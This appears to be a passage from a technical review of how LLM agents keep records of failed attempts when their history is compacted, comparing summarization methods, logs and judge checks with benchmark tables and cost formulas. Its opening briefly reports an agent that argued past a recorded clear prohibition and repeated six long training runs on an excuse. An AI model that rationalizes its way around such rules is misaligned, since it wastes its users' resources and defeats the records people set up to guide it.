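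That record included a cause and a clear prohibition, so a missing diagnosis can't explain the failure. It omitted the conditions under which the result held, which may have left room for the argument. Wang's method would have required the agent to state why the record did not apply, and a person could then have checked the reason. But an agent that is good at finding excuses could still have given one as its reason.

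Software can enforce simple prohibitions. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models often copied a call they had just seen fail, which is one way raw error traces can do harm. The paper suggests blocking the exact text of failed calls. Such a block doesn't depend on the model following advice, but it can't catch close variants. In the export test example, it would stop the agent from setting the time limit to 30 seconds again but not from setting it to 31.

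### What a useful record contains

These results suggest that a failure record should have five parts: the attempt, the observation, the cause, the conditions under which the cause holds, and what to do instead. If the agent changes files, the record also needs to list anything the attempt left behind. Below is a record of attempt B from the export test example.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attempt | Replaced the connection pool with one from another library, to stop the export test from timing out |
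| Observation | Eleven other tests failed |
| Cause | Those tests rely on details of the old pool, according to their error messages |
| Conditions | Holds as long as the eleven tests stay as they are. The attempt did not establish whether the new pool would stop the timeouts |
| Instead | Keep the old pool and look for code that opens connections without closing them |
| Left behind | The source files are restored, but the maximum in the local settings file is still 5. Set it back to 20 |

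An agent should record what it observed separately from what it thinks the cause was, because it may get the cause wrong. A later agent that reads "eleven other tests failed" can look for another explanation, but if the only entry is "the new pool is incompatible with the program", it has no evidence to check that claim against.

It also helps to require evidence for the cause. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) uses an instruction that requires each cause of a failure to be a decision the agent made or failed to make, supported by later events that show the decision was responsible. "The server was slow" would not qualify, because the agent didn't decide it. For attempt B, the decision was to change the pool, and the evidence is in the error messages of the eleven tests. Such a requirement might have exposed the problem in the Bolt Unscrew summaries, which blamed missed clicks without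 good evidence.

Wang's equation study shows why a record should include the conditions under which a result holds. One record gave an amount of smoothing that was safe for gentle waves. Another showed that the same amount was 13 orders of magnitude too small for a steep front. An agent simulating a steep front rejected the first record and followed the second. If the first record had left out that the amount was safe only for gentle waves, the agent would have had good reason to use it.

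The last entry in the table is the hardest to write, because the agent in the example didn't notice that the settings file still had the lowered maximum. A curator with the full history could find the command that lowered it and see that no later command raised it again. This is a more concrete reason to use a separate curator than the tendency to describe failures as near misses.

### Wrong and overly broad records

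Suppose the record of attempt B said only "Do not change the connection pool". This is shorter and close to the truth, but the maximum number of connections is one of the pool's settings. An agent that followed the record strictly would not repeat attempt B, but it would also leave the maximum at 5, so it would never fix the remaining timeouts.

A record can also be wrong from the start. If the agent had wrongly recorded that the database server was down, later agents might have waited for it to come back or asked the user to restart it. The AppWorld experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues showed that false reports of failure do measurable harm.

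A record that wrongly warns against a route is hard to correct because agents that obey it never try the route and so never collect evidence against the warning. The warning then seems to work, whereas the next agent to follow a wrong recommendation finds out that it is wrong. Counting repeated failures doesn't necessarily help. If a website is down for an hour, SearchOS could record ten failures and strengthen its warning each time, although all ten have the same temporary cause.

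Records can also mislead an agent that applies them to a new problem. Wang gave agents the records from the first pair of equations while they worked on a related pair. The agents solved two of four tasks with these records and none without any. But on one of the tasks they failed, the records led the agent to a method that suits the first pair and has the opposite of the intended smoothing effect in the second. Agents with records from the second pair solved three tasks. Adding the first pair's records did not help them solve more, and they failed a task that agents had solved with the first pair's records alone. These are single runs, so chance may explain some of the pattern.

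Checking records before storing them may help. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, the full system tests each memory before storing it. Without these tests, the agent completed 73.4% of the household tasks instead of 96.3%. It did worse with unchecked memories of both kinds than with checked memories of either kind alone. A comparable check for a compaction summary would compare each cause it states with the stored history.

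A record with conditions also allows an agent to decide when a retry is worthwhile. Let q be the probability that the record is wrong or out of date, V the time the route would save if it worked, and c the time a retry takes. On average, the retry pays off if

qV > c.

If retrying the new connection pool takes 10 minutes and could save two hours, it is worthwhile once q exceeds about 8%. Right after attempt B, while the eleven tests are unchanged, q is close to zero. If somebody has since rewritten those tests, q is much higher, and the agent can use the entry on conditions to know to check for this. By the same rule, the six training runs of 100 epochs were not reasonable retries. They took a lot of time, and the agent's claim that the context had changed would justify another run only if the agent could name a change that made overfitting less likely.

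## How can failed attempts be kept when the history is shortened?

To preserve records of failed attempts, developers can change the summarizer's instruction, use a program to attach errors to the summary, keep the records in a separate file, choose a better moment to compact the history, or test a summary before the agent relies on it. Researchers have mostly measured whether such methods raise success rates, which is only indirect evidence of whether they preserve records of failures.

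### Asking for failures in the instruction

The easiest method is to add failed attempts to the list of things a summary should contain. This needs no new software, and the only lasting drawback is the extra text. OpenClaw's instruction has a place for problems that currently block the work, but abandoned ideas don't fit there because they no longer block anything. Hermes Agent, another open-source agent program, uses a numbered list of completed actions and their outcomes, so a change that was later reversed could appear there with its bad result.

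*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several summarization instructions on 168 AppWorld tasks, with compaction at 4,096 tokens. Each model wrote its own summaries and attempted every task twice. The table shows the average share of tasks solved.

| Instruction | Where a failure could go | MiniMax-M3 | Kimi K2.7 Code |
|---|---|---|---|
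| None (full history) | Everything stays | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| OpenClaw | Current obstacles, error messages | 71.4% | 46.1% |
| Hermes | Actions with outcomes, current obstacles | 65.2% | 37.8% |
| *ACON*, longer version | Reminders that prevent repeated errors | 62.5% | 40.2% |
| *ACON*, shorter version | Usually one such reminder | 62.2% | 42.9% |
| TRACE | Corrections learned from errors | 77.1% | 84.5% |

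The Hermes and ACON instructions leave more room for recording failures than OpenClaw's, yet they did worse. The instructions differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that recording failures is harmful.

The instruction from TRACE, the researchers' own method, did best. If an app rejects a call because a parameter has the wrong name, the summarizer has to record the name that works, which keeps the lesson without the failed call. But the instruction also contains a lot of advice about AppWorld, such as where to find a user's contacts and how to finish a task, which the summarizer can pass on to the agent. That may be why Kimi did slightly better with these summaries than with its full history.

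None of these comparisons runs the same instruction with and without a request to include failures, so they can't show what that request contributes.

### Revising the instruction after failures

Developers can learn what a summary needs by studying runs in which compaction seems to have caused the failure. In *ACON*, the agent does each training task twice, once with its full history and once with compaction. If it succeeds only with the full history, another model compares the two runs and describes what compaction lost. The model then rewrites the summarization instruction to prevent such losses, and the researchers keep the rewrite that works best on the same tasks out of several. An optional second stage examines tasks that the agent solved despite compaction, identifies the information it used, and revises the instruction to produce shorter summaries.

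The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 as both agent and summarizer. In the last column, the agent had to search for the answers to eight questions at once.

| History | AppWorld | OfficeBench | Exact answers to eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 56.0% | 76.8% | 36.6% |
| General summarization instruction | 43.5% | 71.6% | 37.6% |
| Instruction after the first stage | 51.2% | 74.7% | 37.3% |
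| Instruction after both stages | 56.5% | 72.6% | 33.5% |

On AppWorld, the final instruction brought the agent's average score back to its full-history level, but the agent still did worse on hard tasks. It solved 30.2% of them with these summaries and 39.7% with its full history, and made up for the loss on easy and medium tasks. With the summaries, it also needed about 23 steps per task instead of 16.

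The method is cheap because a developer pays for it only once. Rewriting the instruction cost less than $2 per benchmark, and running the AppWorld training tasks cost about $20. Comparing successful and failed runs, the method's central idea, added little. When the rewriting model was given only the failed runs, the agent solved 50.6% of the AppWorld tasks instead of 51.2%, a difference of one task.

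The instruction from the first stage has a section for "short reminders that prevent repeat errors" and allows other errors only if they help the agent avoid new ones. The second stage cuts this section to a single reminder unless several are still critical. It keeps information that the agent visibly used, so it may remove failure records even when they work, because an agent that avoids a failed attempt does not visibly use the record of it.

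A reminder can also be wrong. One example in the first instruction is "Memory resets; re-create VARS before use", meaning that the agent has to define its variables again. In Min and colleagues' setup, however, variables remained available. While developing TRACE, they found that the model proposing new instructions often invented this same false rule after a wrong variable name had caused an error. They therefore also gave the model the agent's standing instructions, so that it could check its proposals against them.

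The false reminder may partly explain ACON's low scores in their comparison. They also reused ACON's finished wording, which its developers had optimized in a different setup. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) instead reruns the whole ACON procedure, starting from an OpenClaw-style instruction, which is a fairer test of the method.

### Copying errors by program

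A program can guarantee that certain text survives compaction, whereas a summarizer may ignore part of its instruction. Before compaction, the program selects the tool results marked as errors from those about to be removed, and it adds them to the summary once that is finished. OpenClaw's code copies tool errors this way. The method needs no extra model call, and the summarizer can't make the errors sound milder.

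It only works for failures that a tool reports as errors. In the invented export test, a simple version of such a program would collect the following.

| Event | Marked as an error | What reaches the summary |
|---|---|---|
| The test fails with the longer time limit | Yes | The timeout message |
| The new connection pool breaks eleven tests | Yes | The test errors, possibly cut short |
| The agent lowers the maximum number of connections to 5 | No | Nothing |
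| The agent restores the source files | No | Nothing |
| The agent drops the theory that the server is down | No | Nothing |

The list would show that tests failed but not what the agent had been trying to do. The program could also copy the edit or command before each error, which would help with the first two events. It would still miss the lowered connection limit, because that command worked as intended. In the clinical trial case from CompAct-Bench, the search tool also worked correctly, and the failure was the agent's judgement that the article had too many authors.

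The list would also collect errors that no longer matter, such as a mistyped file name that the agent soon corrected. A developer can limit the number and length of the entries, but this may cut the one informative line from a long error message. Small models also tend to copy failed calls in their context, so an unexplained list of errors could lead them to repeat those errors.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much such a list helps. It is probably most useful as a safeguard alongside a written summary, with the program ensuring that the error is included and the summarizer adding the purpose of the attempt and the cause of the failure.

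### Keeping a log outside the summarized text

Another approach is to write each failure record to a file as soon as the attempt ends. Compaction doesn't change the file, so the record can't get shorter or vaguer from one summary to the next. Jarmak similarly recommends keeping an unaltered record of the run, separate from the summary, so that software can use it to rebuild a summary that left something out.

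*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why some information has to be kept outside the summary. An agent uses a tool that tosses a coin, and later needs the result of one particular toss. A summary with a fixed maximum length must eventually lose some of the results. Belcak and colleagues therefore store every message and let the agent search the store.

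They support this with tests in which agents searched long documents instead of having the full text in their context. On LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 72.6% correctly by searching and 70.8% with the whole text in its context. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well both ways.

In those tests, however, the agent knows from the question what to look for. Nothing prompts an agent to search for a failure it doesn't know about, which may be why the saved histories didn't help in the experiments by Salle and colleagues.

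The software could insert the log after every summary, as Wang and colleagues did with their list of users' rules. The agent would then always have the records, but they would use tokens in every call. Alternatively, the software could search the log before each action and show the agent only matching records, much as SearchOS does with its signatures of failed actions. For example, a new edit to the time limit would bring up attempt A, and most other actions would bring up nothing. This would use fewer tokens, but it would miss a similar attempt that involves a different file or command.

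### Delaying compaction after a failure

One engineer has proposed, without an experiment to support the idea, that software should not compact an agent's history just after a failed action. At that point, the history contains the error message but not yet the agent's explanation of it. Waiting a few more steps can also give the agent time to drop a wrong explanation, as it did in the export test with the theory that the server was down.

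Delaying compaction requires spare room in the context window. Belcak and colleagues set two limits, for example 18,000 tokens to start compaction and 24,000 as the maximum, so that the model has space to write its summary. A delay could use a similar reserve. It would also need a cap of a few steps, since an agent that fails repeatedly might otherwise never reach a good moment to compact.

An experiment by Min and colleagues suggests that recent events lose influence when they are summarized. At points after a compaction, the researchers sampled the agent's next action 24 times with the full history and 24 times with each of three shorter versions. They then measured how far the choices made with each shorter version differed from those made with the full history, where 0 means no difference.

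| What happened to the turns since the previous compaction | Difference from full history |
|---|---|
| Kept word for word | 0.149 |
| Included in the new summary | 0.233 |
| Left out | 0.289 |

Omitting these turns rather than keeping them raised the difference by 0.140. Summarizing them avoided 0.056 of that increase, or about 40%, so most of their influence was lost. The measurement combines successes and failures.

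This is a reason to protect a fresh failure, but a system can do that without delaying the summary. Many systems keep the latest turns word for word, which preserves a recent error. A delay has an added benefit only if the agent works out the cause of the error during the extra steps.

### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

A summarizer has to predict what the agent will need. *Slipstream* avoids part of this problem by letting the agent keep working for a while before the summary takes effect, then checking the summary against what the agent did.

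When the history reaches the threshold, the summarizer starts work while the agent continues with its full history. During this time, the agent completed an average of 3.7 steps on SWE-bench Verified and 2.1 on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions. Because the summarizer has not seen these steps, they are an independent test of its summary.

A judge model receives the summary and the new steps. It gives one score from 0 to 10 for whether the agent pursued the items that the summary lists as open, and another for whether the summary contains the facts that the agent relied on. If the average is at least 7, the software replaces the history with the summary and adds the new steps word for word. Otherwise, the software pauses the agent and repairs the summary, using the judge's diagnosis and the relevant evidence. If a repair isn't possible, the software uses ordinary compaction.

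The researchers use three real runs to illustrate the errors they want to catch. In the first, described earlier, the summary dropped the correct person.

| What the history contained | What the summary contained | What the agent then did |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidates, one of them partially verified | Only the two unverified candidates | Never checked the right person |
| Remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone | Remove the function everywhere | Broke the code, and tests failed |
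| The 18-inch performer is Tom Thumb | The performer is Jeffrey Hudson | Searched for the wrong person |

None of these cases involves a lost failed attempt. But about 90% of the failures that the researchers attributed to compaction were omissions, like the first case, and omitting a failed attempt would be the same kind of failure.

The next table compares ordinary summaries with checked ones. Each range covers three compaction thresholds, from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens for coding and from 16,000 to 64,000 for web research.

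| Model and benchmark | Ordinary summaries | Checked summaries | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 20.4–23.4% | 29.2–30.8% | 6.4–8.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, SWE-bench Verified | 29.6–38.0% | 35.8–40.6% | 2.6–6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, BrowseComp | 52.7–55.3% | 57.3–58.0% | 2.7–4.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, BrowseComp | 46.7–52.0% | 48.7–53.3% | 1.3–3.4 |

Accuracy improved in all twelve combinations. The runs also took 11% to 40% less time, because the agent no longer waited for the summarizer. The BrowseComp percentages are consistent with 150 questions, which would make the smallest gain two questions. Both models are small. The researchers report no scores with the full history, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy lost to compaction the method recovers.

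A further test on SWE-bench Verified separated the effect of the check from that of the change in timing. When the agent kept working during compaction but the software accepted every summary, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary compaction, so the gain seems to come from the check and the repairs. The result is also mild evidence that a short delay doesn't help much, because the agent in this version also had its latest few steps word for word. Two models with 2 and 3 billion parameters produced most of the improvement when used as the judge, so the judge doesn't need to be a strong model.

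The largest gain, 8.8 points of accuracy, is a little surprising because the judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of the summaries on coding tasks. If each run had five compactions and the judge rejected 7% of summaries, about 30% of runs would contain at least one rejected summary. The repairs would then have to turn three in ten of those runs from failures into successes. That is possible, but only if the few rejected summaries were very damaging.

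For failed attempts, the check has two gaps. First, it averages the scores, so a summary with 10 for the plan and 4 for the facts passes, although a 4 on the judge's scale means that some key information is missing. Second, the judge doesn't receive the original history, so it can only notice a missing fact if the agent uses it within the next few steps. If the agent writes in its reasoning that a longer time limit did not help, the judge can see that the summary lacks this. But if the agent has moved on to another part of the program, it may not mention attempt A for hours.

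### Counting repeated actions

Min and colleagues tested summaries at 590 compactions in AppWorld by comparing what the agent did next when given the summary with what it did when given the original text. These appear to be the same compactions that Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence. In the first action after compaction, the summary led to about 11 more errors per 100 continuations than the original text. Repeated calls rose by only about 3 per 100 in that first action, but by more from the second action onwards.

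TRACE turns this comparison into a way of improving the instruction. At each of 12 compactions that had led to errors, the summarizer writes three different summaries. The score of a summary is

score = average bad actions with the original text − average bad actions with the summary,

where a bad action is one that causes an error or repeats an earlier call. Subtracting the two averages allows for the mistakes that the agent would have made anyway. Another model then receives the best and the worst summary from each compaction, without seeing what the agent did, and proposes five new instructions. The researchers keep the one with which the agent most often solves a separate set of tasks twice in a row.

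We would expect an agent to repeat a failed call if its shortened history omits the failure, so this score measures the problem more directly than an overall success rate does. However, it also counts repeats of successful calls, and it can't detect a silent mistake such as the lowered connection limit. It requires an environment that software can reset, which is easy with simulated apps but impossible once an agent has sent a real email.

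### Do the best summaries leave out failures?

Belcak and colleagues argue that a good summary is a brief for the remaining work rather than an account of the past. Their most accurate summaries contained an almost word-for-word copy of the task, the agent's current work and intentions, and whatever the next steps required, such as a plan, the conditions for finishing and the location of useful files. This list does not include failed attempts, and the argument appears to count against recording them.

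Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did well with very short histories when tested on six benchmarks with long tasks, with compaction starting at thresholds between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens. Accuracy fell by more than two percentage points in at most five of the 22 combinations tested for each model. Even with compaction after every action, Opus solved 70.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.0% with its full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4%, compared with 84.4%. Some open models lost much more accuracy. Qwen3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6% at the lowest threshold.

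The agents' success does not show that they can do without a record of their failures, because the researchers' instruction for coding tasks has a heading for dead ends, defined as "failed approaches that should not be repeated". Their instruction for other tasks also covers what failed. They report no test with and without these items, and no figures for the comparison behind their description of the best summaries. The lists of dead ends may have contributed to the agents' success or made no difference.

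Many of the runs also contained little or no compaction. On SWE-bench Verified, the median run had no compactions at the highest threshold, and only one for Opus and two for GPT-5.6 Sol at the lowest. The results are good evidence that strong models can work from short summaries, but they don't show what those summaries can leave out. A simple test would be to delete the heading for dead ends and repeat the runs at the lowest threshold.

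### When a failure record pays for itself

A record takes up space in every later call, so it has to prevent enough wasted work to justify its cost. Let r be the length of the record in tokens, n the number of later calls that include it, R the cost of repeating the failed attempt, and d the amount by which the record lowers the probability of a repeat. The record saves tokens on average if

dR > nr.

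The numbers here are invented. A record of 300 tokens that stays in the context for 100 further calls costs 30,000 input tokens. If repeating the attempt costs 200,000 tokens, and all tokens have the same price, the record pays for itself when

d > 30,000 / 200,000 = 0.15.

It has to lower the chance of a repeat by more than 15 percentage points, for example from 40% to below 25%.

Providers often charge less for cached input, which is text at the start of a call that the model has already processed in an earlier one. Belcak and colleagues estimate costs using a tenth of the normal price for cached input. At that price, if the record is new in the first call and cached in the other 99, it costs as much as 300 + 99 × 30 = 3,270 new tokens.

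Caching also makes the repeated attempt cheaper, because each step rereads the same history. In the full-history runs by Belcak and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, 86% to 95% of the input was cached. If 90% of the 200,000 tokens are cached input billed at a tenth of the normal price and the rest are new, the repeat costs as much as 20,000 + 18,000 = 38,000 new tokens.

| Assumption | Cost of the record | Cost of a repeat | Reduction needed |
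|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens at the same price | 30,000 | 200,000 | 15 points |
| Only the record is cached | 3,270 | 200,000 | 1.6 points |
| The record and 90% of the repeat are cached | 3,270 | 38,000 | 8.6 points |

The third row is more realistic than the second, where keeping records appears to cost almost nothing. Compaction also interferes with caching, as *ACON* points out, because the new summary differs from the text it replaces. A developer can reduce this cost by placing the records before the summary, directly after the unchanged task description.

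A record's effect on the agent's behaviour matters more than the price of its tokens. In the Bolt Unscrew retries, agents with a memory of the dead end returned to it about as often as agents without one, so d was close to zero and such a record would not save money at any token price. A record should also be shorter when repeating the failure uses few tokens. If raising the time limit again uses 5,000 tokens, a 300-token record of attempt A loses money at equal prices even if it always prevents the repeat. A 20-token note, such as "a longer time limit did not help because no connections were free", uses 2,000 tokens over the same 100 calls and saves money if it lowers the chance of a repeat by more than 40 percentage points.

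The formula counts only the effort of repeating an attempt, so it undervalues a note about a change the attempt left in place, such as the lowered connection limit.
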